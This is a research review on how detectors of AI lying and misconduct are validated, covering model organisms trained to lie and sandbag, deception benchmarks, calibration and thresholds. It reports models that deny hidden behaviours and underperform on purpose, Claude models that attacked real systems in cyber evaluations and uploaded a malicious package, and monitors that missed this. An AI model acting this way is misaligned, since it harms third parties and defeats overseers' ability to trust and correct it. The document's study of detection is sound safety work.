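Where true labels exist, even poor judges can be worth keeping. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combined panels of 38 to 174 automated judges on four benchmarks with known answers, using half of each benchmark to learn how far to trust each judge. On one benchmark, keeping all 174 judges gave a log loss (a penalty for confident wrong probabilities) of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the best five. A judge that is reliably wrong is still useful, because the method can reverse its vote. Li proves this only for judges with independent errors, though in the experiments the advantage persisted after judges from the same family were removed. The method also needs true labels to learn from, and nobody can supply those for a model's intent.

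### What disagreement among judges can prove

Researchers can learn something about their judges without any true labels. If two judges give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question that has one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. Adding up over all the cases,

errors of judge 1 + errors of judge 2 = disagreements + 2 × shared errors

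Suppose two judges label the same 100 transcripts, and each is allowed at most five mistakes. If they disagree on 14, they have made at least 14 mistakes between them, so at least one judge has made more than five. The disagreements don't show which judge did, or whether both did, since the mistakes could be split 14 to 0 or 7 to 7.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalises this reasoning to questions with more than two possible verdicts. The method checks, for every possible tally of correct answers, whether all the judges could have met the required accuracy. If they could not have done so under any tally, it raises an alarm, which cannot be false provided that the test has right answers.

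The paper's illustration seems to contain a mistake. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie, and the paper reports that they can't both have been more than 50% accurate on all three verdicts. But the published counts allow an answer key with 7 wins for the first answer, 13 for the second and 5 ties, under which both graders could exceed 50% on all three. This doesn't affect the general argument.

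On the chatbot rules, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 disagreed on 22% of the replies they both marked. If each check has one right answer, at least one judge is wrong in every disagreement, so their error rates on these replies must average at least 11%. The other two judges outvoted GPT-5.4 on about 17% of replies, but that doesn't prove GPT-5.4 wrong.

There is no corresponding upper bound, because the number of shared errors is unknown. Judges that always agree could all be wrong, just as ten matching samples can all repeat one misconception. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests adding a human answer key as one more grader. If the alarm sounds only after the key is added, the judges or the key may be wrong, or the test may have no right answers.

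## Models trained to misbehave as a source of known labels

If a transcript can't show whether a model lied, researchers can try to settle the question before the model answers. They train a model to misbehave, called a model organism, or prompt an ordinary model to lie, then test whether a detector separates the false answers from honest ones. For example, in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to underperform on maths questions in English and to deny doing so. Because they know the model underperforms, they can label each denial as false without a judge.

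Training controls what a model says more reliably than what it believes. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false when making it. A model trained to say that the sky is green is therefore lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the statement, or have learned to produce it by reflex, with no belief about it at the time. In either case, a lie detector is right not to flag the statement, but the benchmark counts this as a missed lie.

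### Reflex, role-play or changed belief

Smith and colleagues identify three ways in which an apparent case of strategic deception can be something else.

Researchers trained a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name was Alice. The model has probably just learned a conditioned response to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Only testing it in changed circumstances would show whether it has a strategy.

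**Role-play.** *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) pressures models to state falsehoods. In one prompt, the model plays a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed the scene was real. When they asked it who had most likely written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. They caution that asking about a prompt's realism may itself make the model suspicious.

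When a system prompt says that Gemini is Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini answers that it is Qwen, and it is hard to get it to change that answer. A benchmark built on the assumption that Gemini still believes it is Gemini would count the answer as a lie. Smith and colleagues think the prompt changed the model's belief instead. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which is evidence against the explanation that Gemini was merely obeying the prompt.

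They also assess five ways around these problems.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Look for known falsehoods, not deceptive intent | Such cases are easier to produce | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | The label is clear if the model states its intent | Deception that the model doesn't write down counts as honest |
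| Train a model organism | It can lie often and hide the fact persistently | Researchers still have to test whether it holds the intended belief |
| Study misbehaviour that arises by itself | A model's actions can reveal beliefs | Each case has many possible explanations |
| Train on simple lies and hope the detector generalises | It may work | Nobody can check without confirmed cases of strategic deception |

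Smith and colleagues consider all five worth pursuing but none sufficient. They object to the last because a developer would need evidence of generalisation before pausing a release over a detector's warning. They do not claim that generalisation will fail.

### Weak evidence of belief in earlier model organisms

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms that anyone can download. For three of them, including the AuditBench models from Sheshadri and colleagues, the original researchers checked only that the models misbehaved as intended. The creators of one family wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", which means underperforming on purpose.

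Three other families came with some evidence of belief, but a learned pattern could explain that evidence. One model gives hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training text. It may have inferred the word or only learned which hints to give.

The best evidence was for a family called Gender Secret, whose models treat the user as a woman or as a man but deny knowing which. Cooney and colleagues tested this with new questions that involve the user's gender without asking about it, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective has to agree. An earlier model trained to treat the user as female assumed the user was a man 23% of the time, and one trained to treat the user as male assumed this 49% of the time. These results suggest that the belief is less firm than the original tests implied, but they don't disprove it, because a model can answer some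 of these questions without using the belief.

Confessions are unreliable evidence too. Many organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The ordinary version of that model confessed to four AuditBench flaws it had never learned, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models falsely confessed on at most 2.5%. One organism built on Llama answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked whether it had a secret objective.

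Some benchmarks of lying also inherit faulty answer keys. One asks a model multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and labels a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question sounds harmless. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key. It disagreed with the key on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and on 13% of those labelled as honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, and the errors had nothing to do with the detector's score, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to score

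0.5 + (0.90 − 0.5)(0.66 + 0.87 − 1) = 0.71

This calculation is pessimistic because the checking model makes mistakes, and because a model that believes a wrong answer in the answer key can still lie about it.

### Thirteen organisms that state their beliefs in their reasoning

To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. The organisms have seven hidden behaviours between them, such as inventing academic citations on AI safety. When asked directly about its behaviour, an organism writes in its reasoning that it has the behaviour, then denies it in the visible answer. For instance, a Gender Secret organism writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender.

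The researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Since training had included such reasoning, a model might have learned to write the belief down without holding it, so they tested two of the behaviours on unfamiliar tasks. The Gender Secret organisms assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases for one Qwen model and 78% for the other. The organisms that underperform on maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as word puzzles.

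For comparison, the researchers also prompted 31 models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia questions that they answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested four detectors, of which three don't read the model's reasoning:

- The Apollo probe is a classifier that scores the model's internal states as it gives its answer.
- The follow-up probe does the same at the moment the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question about whether it has just lied.
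- The unrelated-questions classifier asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions on other matters and uses the probabilities of the two replies.

The fourth detector is an LLM judge that reads both the reasoning and the answer. The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The table gives medians.

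| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained organisms. Cooney and colleagues say that the medians for prompted lies come from the same models as the organisms, but those medians don't quite match their scores for the two Qwen models. The unrelated-questions classifier, for example, scored 0.76 and 0.80 on the Qwen models. The size of each detector's drop is therefore uncertain, but all three detectors' scores drop substantially with either set of figures.

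AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy. The Apollo probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer in about three pairs out of four, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary text no longer separated lies from honest answers.

A researcher with only the prompted lies would have reached a much more hopeful conclusion, because all four detectors were better at detecting those lies in more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

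The fall could come from the training or from the kind of lie. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues prompted a Qwen model without that training to show the Gender Secret behaviour. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored only 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail on this kind of lie even without the training. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, so the training is the likely cause of its fall.

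Other studies confirm that success on one kind of labelled lie poorly predicts success on another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested six kinds of probe on an earlier Gender Secret organism after training them on other lies, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.29 to 0.61. A probe trained on half of the Gender Secret responses and tested on the other half scored 1.00. The lies were thus easy to separate from the honest answers with labelled examples from the same organism, but an auditor looking for an unknown flaw has no such examples. The perfect score also doesn't show that the probe detected dishonesty, since it could have learned any difference between the lies and the honest answers.

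Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a similar gap across ten sets of deceptive responses. A standard probe averaged 0.689, and choosing the best probe for each set using that set's labels raised the average to 0.797. On one part of MASK, the standard probe scored 0.374, which means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

### Proving a hidden belief is already lie detection

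To confirm that a model trained to misbehave is lying, researchers have to find out what it believes despite what it says, which is the task of a lie detector. They can therefore test a new detector only on lies that some other method has already exposed, as Smith et al. and Cooney et al. both point out.

An invented example shows how this distorts a score. Suppose models tell 100 lies, and the hidden belief appears in the written reasoning for 40 of them. The researchers keep those 40 and discard the rest as unconfirmed. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 36 of the 40, so they report that it catches 90% of lies. If it would miss the other 60 because they leave no trace in the reasoning, it catches only 36% of all the lies.

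Cooney and colleagues say that their judge's score of 0.82 is partly an artefact of this kind, because they selected responses in which the belief was readable. The judge seems to rely heavily on written reasoning. On prompted lies, it scored 0.97 and 0.95 for the two Qwen models, but only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.52 for Gemma 2 9B, which answer without a separate reasoning stage.

Hiding the reasoning from a detector, as the researchers did with the other three detectors, removes the most direct advantage but doesn't make the sample representative. Lies that appear in the reasoning may also be easier to find by other means, which Cooney and colleagues list as an open question.

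Selecting organisms that lie consistently could make a sampling-based detector perform worse. Seven behaviours in two models should have produced 14 organisms, but Cooney and colleagues dropped one because it didn't lie consistently enough to provide training data for the detectors. The remaining 13 lie consistently, so their repeated answers probably agree and have low semantic entropy. The researchers didn't test semantic entropy. If it failed on these organisms, the selection would be part of the reason, and semantic entropy might still detect a model that misbehaves erratically.

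### Benchmarks that use consistency to define belief

MASK needs no specially trained model, because it compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Ren and colleagues ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. A model that answers inconsistently is recorded as having "no belief" and cannot be counted as lying.

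This separates lying from ignorance better than an answer key could, because a model that believes a falsehood and repeats it under pressure is inaccurate but honest. Of the ten models with rates listed in the paper, Grok 2 lied most often, on 63.0% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, on 26.6%.

Ren and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. On 150 examples, the automatic labels agreed with labels based on manual marking 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether its earlier statement had been true, and its replies agreed with the labels 83.6% of the time. This second result supports the claim that the model can tell the statement was false. It doesn't rule out role-play, because a model that had only been playing a role would give the same reply once outside it.

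Consistency is also imperfect evidence of belief. Suppose a model is unsure about a yes-or-no fact and answers "yes" in 80% of runs, whatever the prompt. If its answers to the related questions vary in the same way, all five neutral answers agree about 33% of the time. In about 20% of those cases, the answer under pressure contradicts them, and MASK counts the contradiction as a lie even though the answers only varied at random.

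The more serious problem for a sampling-based detector is that the benchmark's labels are already based on consistency. The effect depends on which answers the detector compares.

If a sampling-based detector compares the neutral answers with the answer under pressure, it repeats the labelling procedure and will have an AUROC close to 1. If it compares only the neutral answers with one another, its score depends on which cases the researchers include. Suppose 100 examples contain 40 lies, 30 honest answers and 30 cases of "no belief". The lies and honest answers all have consistent neutral answers, so they tie, and the AUROC between those two groups is 0.5. If the researchers count "no belief" as a form of not lying, as MASK's overall score does, each lie scores higher on consistency than those 30 cases and ties with the 30 honest answers. Agreement then has an AUROC of 0.75 for detecting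 lies and semantic entropy has 0.25, though neither figure reflects deception.

A detector could instead run the pressure prompt many times to get new data, but the labels already exclude the facts on which the model was unsettled. An honest model's answers would vary on those facts and set off false alarms, so excluding them would make the detector look more accurate than it is. To validate a consistency detector independently, researchers need evidence of belief from another source, such as the model's actions or its written reasoning.

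The same rule affects comparisons between models. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which gives them more opportunities to be recorded as lying. The researchers avoid this in part of their analysis by leaving out the "no belief" cases.

### When an auditor can do without proof of belief

Cooney and colleagues describe a strong hope and a weak hope for how lie detectors could be used. The strong hope is that a detector will support claims such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control". The weak hope is that it will be one of several tools that help an auditor decide where to look.

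The weak hope needs much less evidence. Researchers have to show that a model organism misbehaves and that the detector helps to catch it, but they don't have to establish what the model believes. It is even acceptable for the detector to respond to something that merely accompanies lying. Cooney and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that the aim is to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. A model could also have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to confess, and even a perfect lie detector would then miss it.

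They still focus on the strong hope, because a single dangerous act can be hard to tell from a mistake that won't recur. Evidence that the model also had a harmful goal would be a reason to expect more attempts. No detector they tested comes close to that standard. Even on prompted lies, the best detector that doesn't use written reasoning reached only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in the study.

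For semantic entropy, the weak hope is more practical to test. An experimenter could run a model trained to misbehave repeatedly, label its conduct from a log, and measure whether variation across runs predicts misconduct, without having to determine what the model believes. The model might still be unrealistic. Cooney and colleagues warn that theirs probably retain similarities to prompted models, and nobody trained them to evade the detectors.

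### What research on human lies found about labels

Psychologists and computer scientists have faced the same labelling problem in studying human lies. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on programs that detect lies from text. Across 3,653 classifiers, the pooled accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

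Only 36 of the reports (12.46%) used statements that researchers could fully verify, for instance descriptions of a video they had also seen. In 110 reports, experimenters typically told some participants to lie and others to tell the truth, but could not check individual statements. Another 75 relied on inference, such as treating a court's decision as proof that a witness had lied.

After adjusting for other differences between the studies, Loconte and colleagues found that accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher with unverifiable labels than with verifiable ones. They suggest that assigning people to lie may separate truth from deception more cleanly than real life does. People often mix true memories into their lies, and even participants told to be truthful may add false details. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower with labels inferred from plausible evidence, such as court decisions, which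 is what we would expect if many of those labels were wrong.

Prompting a model to lie resembles telling a participant to lie, because the experimenter knows the instruction but not whether the subject followed it as intended. The human results are associations between studies rather than an experiment, and they exclude lies told by language models, so the 5.7 points cannot be used to correct AI benchmarks. The falls that Cooney and colleagues measured are also several times larger. The lesson from both is that a poorly verified label can make a detector look better as well as worse.

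Another flaw in the human data is that about a quarter of the reports used collections in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowdworkers. A classifier could therefore score well by learning who wrote a review. A probe for prompted lies may similarly learn to recognise the instruction to lie, as Kumar's probes seem to have done.

Loconte and colleagues describe a trade-off they consider unresolved. Lies collected from real life are more realistic but rarely have verified labels, while laboratory lies have better labels but may be too simple.

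### Misconduct that nobody planned

Misbehaviour that arises without deliberate training avoids the question of whether a model trained to misbehave is realistic, but someone has to investigate each case to label it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) gave the first account of three such cases, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

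In July, Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own statements.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. Investigators tested that statement in several ways:

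- They showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way at only 1% of its actions.
- They reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs.
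- They told it outright that the host was on the public internet. It then never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.
- They asked whether its actions might cause real harm. It acknowledged this in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note.

Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its tools for reading internal states gave only weak hints of unspoken doubt. The upload can therefore be firmly labeled as harmful conduct, but it is still unclear whether the model lied about the simulation, even after far more investigation than any benchmark could give each case.

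Repeated sampling changed the interpretation of another incident. An internal research model stopped attacking when it recognised the name of a real company, so it appeared to behave well once the facts were clear. When investigators reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If each further stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the chance that the model had stopped would reach one half after about 12 stretches. If the decisions are strongly correlated, the model might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but in either case the original transcript was a poor guide to how the model tends to behave.

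These labels also have weaknesses. Investigators relied heavily on LLM judges to classify the reruns, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. The company also has an interest in how people see its models, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

Natural cases of misconduct are too few to validate a detector statistically. Anthropic's automated search of about 481 million transcripts found four incidents, comprising seven runs. That count would leave out any misconduct the search can't detect, just as the model organisms leave out lies that leave no trace. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts did not include the set containing the fourth incident.

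The incidents can still reveal failures that tests on the organisms would miss. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitors also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. The reasoning of Cooney and colleagues' organisms acknowledges what their answers deny, whereas Mythos 5's reasoning defended its conduct. A judge's score of 0.82 on the organisms therefore gives little indication of how it would handle reasoning like Mythos 5's.

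## Calibration curves, thresholds and sample sizes

A developer who receives a warning about a model needs to know how likely the warning is to be right. For that, the detector must be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 70% of the cases to which a calibrated detector assigns a 70% probability of misconduct contain misconduct. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how well the detector ranks cases.

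### Building a calibration curve

To draw a calibration curve, researchers group cases with known outcomes by predicted probability. They then plot each group's average prediction against the share of its cases in which the predicted event happened. For example, they might ask a model each of 1,000 trivia questions many times, and use the share of samples that give the most common answer as the probability that this answer is correct.

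| Agreement among samples | Questions | Average agreement | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 100 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 40% to 60% | 200 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 60% to 80% | 200 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 80% to 100% | 500 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

With perfect calibration, every gap would be 0 and the points would lie on a diagonal line. Here the model is overconfident in every group. Expected calibration error (ECE) sums the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the questions:

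0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.155

A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful. This model is right on 59% of the questions, so assigning a probability of 0.59 to every question would give an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Halving all of the detector's probabilities would raise the ECE to about 0.22 but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the questions would stay in the same order.

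Among real detectors, too, the best-calibrated one may not be the best at ranking answers. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six hallucination detectors on 600 answers from small models. Semantic entropy had the lowest ECE, at 0.083, but only after Cherif corrected the direction of its scores, which had been higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer gave the best ranking, with an AUROC of 0.688.

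Raw entropy isn't a probability at all, and with ten samples it can exceed 2. To convert it, researchers fit a curve to labelled cases, for example

probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bH))

where H is the entropy and a and b are the numbers that best match the labels. If b is positive, the conversion keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. All the information about how often a given entropy goes with an error comes from the labels. If they come from easy trivia, the fitted probabilities may be far too low for difficult medical questions.

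### Whether answer frequencies match accuracy

The share of samples that agree is a number between 0 and 1, so researchers can compare it directly with accuracy. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) did this by asking a model the same question 100 times. For every model, more frequent answers were more accurate, and for o1-preview, accuracy roughly equaled the frequency of the answer.

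In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, with more than 650 experiments on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

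Their explanation starts from how base models learn. Suppose that, for each question in some group, a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right on only 60% of the questions. Making the most common answer slightly less likely on all those questions would improve the model's predictions of the correct text. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would help. They argue, with less complete proofs, that training finds these easy improvements if the model can tell from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed.

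Two common steps break these conditions. Training on human preferences or other rewards no longer penalises the model for misplaced probability, and the instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, a version trained to imitate good answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences made its calibration much worse. Step-by-step reasoning breaks the other condition, because the model can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. On maths, base models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer to the school problems was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more frequent than the second most common.

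*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found a similar effect of instruction tuning in the probabilities that six models assigned to multiple-choice options. ECE was on average 0.158 higher for the tuned versions in chat format than for the base versions. For Qwen3 4B, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24 while accuracy improved from 68% to 73%.

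High agreement among samples can be misleading on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 samples per question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on an answer to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher, at 0.41 compared with 0.30. The smaller model's ECE was lower, at 0.22, when participants prompted it to reason step by step. The participants did not record exact model versions, but Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again got an ECE of 0.41 for GPT-4.1.

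Reasoning also changes how often errors repeat. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning on and off, so the weights were the same in both modes. The probability that two wrong answers to the same question matched was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the 8B model on a set of maths problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, so voting among samples did not suffer much overall. But in the 8B model, one confidence signal, the probability of the final answer, tended to be higher for correct answers when reasoning was off and for wrong answers when it was on. A detector fitted to that signal in one mode would have flagged correct answers instead of wrong ones in the other.

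Agents can be better calibrated on tasks with known answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared agreement between runs with correctness and found ECEs from 0.09 for Llama to 0.17 for Gemini. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the four models, but left about four in ten tasks unanswered.

These results are averages over questions. If 95% of a model's unanimous answers are right, its confidence is nearly calibrated, but the other 5% may be misconceptions that it repeats in every sample. Nakkiran and colleagues note that TruthfulQA's misconceptions fall outside the conditions of their theory, so poor calibration on that benchmark would be consistent with the theory.

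### What a curve for misalignment would plot

Suppose a detector assigns each of 200 transcripts a 70% probability of misconduct. To check that figure, researchers have to determine how many of the 200 contain misconduct. If logs record the misconduct, such as opening a forbidden file, researchers can plot the true share, and the calibration curve shows how closely the detector's probabilities match the actual rates.

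If an LLM judge supplies the labels, the curve plots the share of transcripts that the judge flags. In the deception study by Asad and colleagues, the judge, GPT-5-Nano, was instructed not to flag a response when the evidence didn't clearly distinguish deception from an innocent explanation. A detector calibrated to those labels could support the claim that GPT-5-Nano would flag about 70% of similar responses, which is useful if the detector is a faster substitute for the judge. It couldn't show that 70% of the responses are deceptive, because the labels count all doubtful cases as honest.

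*WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, examines whether a suspicion of 0.6 corresponds to deception about 60% of the time. It scores players' suspicions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Its measure of detection accuracy compares the other players' judgements with each speaker's report of whether it lied. A calibration curve based on those reports would calibrate suspicion only to the deception that models report.

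Labels taken from prompts have a similar limit. In Kumar's study, the model had answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, despite the instruction to lie, and the probes could not distinguish these answers from real lies. If researchers calibrated such a probe to these labels, an output of 0.90 would be the probability that the prompt contained an instruction to lie, while the probability that the answer was actually false would be only about 0.53 to 0.64.

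Model organisms provide firmer labels for conduct, but researchers decide how many bad cases to include. A probability of 0.80 from a test set that is half misconduct corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. If misconduct occurs in 0.1% of real transcripts, multiplying those odds by 0.001/0.999 lowers the probability to 0.4%. This adjustment assumes that misconduct in the released model produces the same scores as misconduct in the organisms. The calibration supports claims about other models only to the extent that they resemble the organisms tested.

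Claims about a whole model, like the 5% claim in the strong hope that Cooney and colleagues describe, are even harder to calibrate. Each model contributes one data point, so researchers need many comparable models, some with hidden goals and some without. With only 13 organisms, the observed share with hidden goals in a group of three can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is too coarse to check a claim of 5%.

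### Why thresholds do not travel

Suppose that, at its chosen threshold, a detector flags 80% of transcripts that contain misconduct and 5% of honest ones. The share of its flags that are correct depends on the base rate of misconduct, as it does with a judge's flags. The table gives the counts for 100,000 transcripts.

| Base rate of misconduct | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
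|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24,000 | 3,500 | 87% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The detector's alarms would look trustworthy on a test set where 30% of transcripts contain misconduct, but at a base rate of 0.1%, reviewers would read about 63 flagged transcripts to find one real case. For half the flags to be correct at that base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.08% without the detector missing more real cases.

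The false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold also changes with the data. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One detector, with its threshold set to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

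A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily help. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studied guardrails that compare the wording of agents' replies. The calibrated threshold gave no false alarms on 192 harmless cases for either of two models, but with new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. The stricter threshold also cut correct detections on the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

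Harmless cases that resemble harmful ones are especially hard to classify. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five probes that had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on a broad set of requests. On 70 closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, the AUROCs fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At the original thresholds, each probe flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

AUROC reveals little about these problems because it averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that use an agent's internal states to predict whether it will carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent misbehaved. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms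 produced false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The test had slightly fewer cases of misbehavior than the 40 Gao had planned for, so the exact detection rates are uncertain.

Gao also points out that an alarm rate needs a unit, such as runs or tasks. If a monitor falsely flags 5% of honest runs and an agent makes ten honest attempts at a task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, provided the errors are independent. A developer who planned for false alarms on 5% of tasks would get them on eight times as many.

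### A deception probe with the wrong threshold

A small error in setting a threshold can account for much of a published result. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues, who later tested this probe on their organisms, rebuilt it and could match the published figure only by reproducing an apparent discrepancy between the written method and the released code.

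The probe scores each token, and an answer's score is the average over its tokens. The written method sets the threshold at the score that 1% of ordinary answers exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from those answers and used the score that 1% of the tokens exceed. When the threshold was set from answer scores, the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The fall means the original threshold was too low and wrongly flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. Short answers could cause this. Suppose 98 ordinary answers have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and two have 10 tokens each, all scoring 0.9. Only 20 of the 9,820 tokens score 0.9, so a threshold just above 0.1 flags 0.2% of the tokens but 2% of the answers.

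The correction doesn't change how the probe ranks answers, so its AUROC stays the same. The probe is still informative, but a developer who relied on the published figure would expect to miss one lie in 25 but would actually miss more than one in four. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes to the method produced large changes in the detection rate at a fixed threshold.

Developers can set a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate without any labelled misconduct. They need only ordinary cases, and if misconduct is rare, a random sample of real traffic is close enough. Tehabsim and colleagues reset their thresholds on real users' prompts and controlled false alarms better, but the new thresholds missed a large share of some types of attack, even where the AUROC was high. To measure the detection rate, researchers still need confirmed bad cases like those that will occur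 in deployment.

### How much ten clean runs can rule out

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate p and its runs are independent. The probability that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability equals 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, p is 0.26. Ten clean runs are thus compatible with a model that misbehaves a quarter of the time. Solving for n instead gives the number of clean runs needed to exclude a given rate:

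n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Rate to exclude | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

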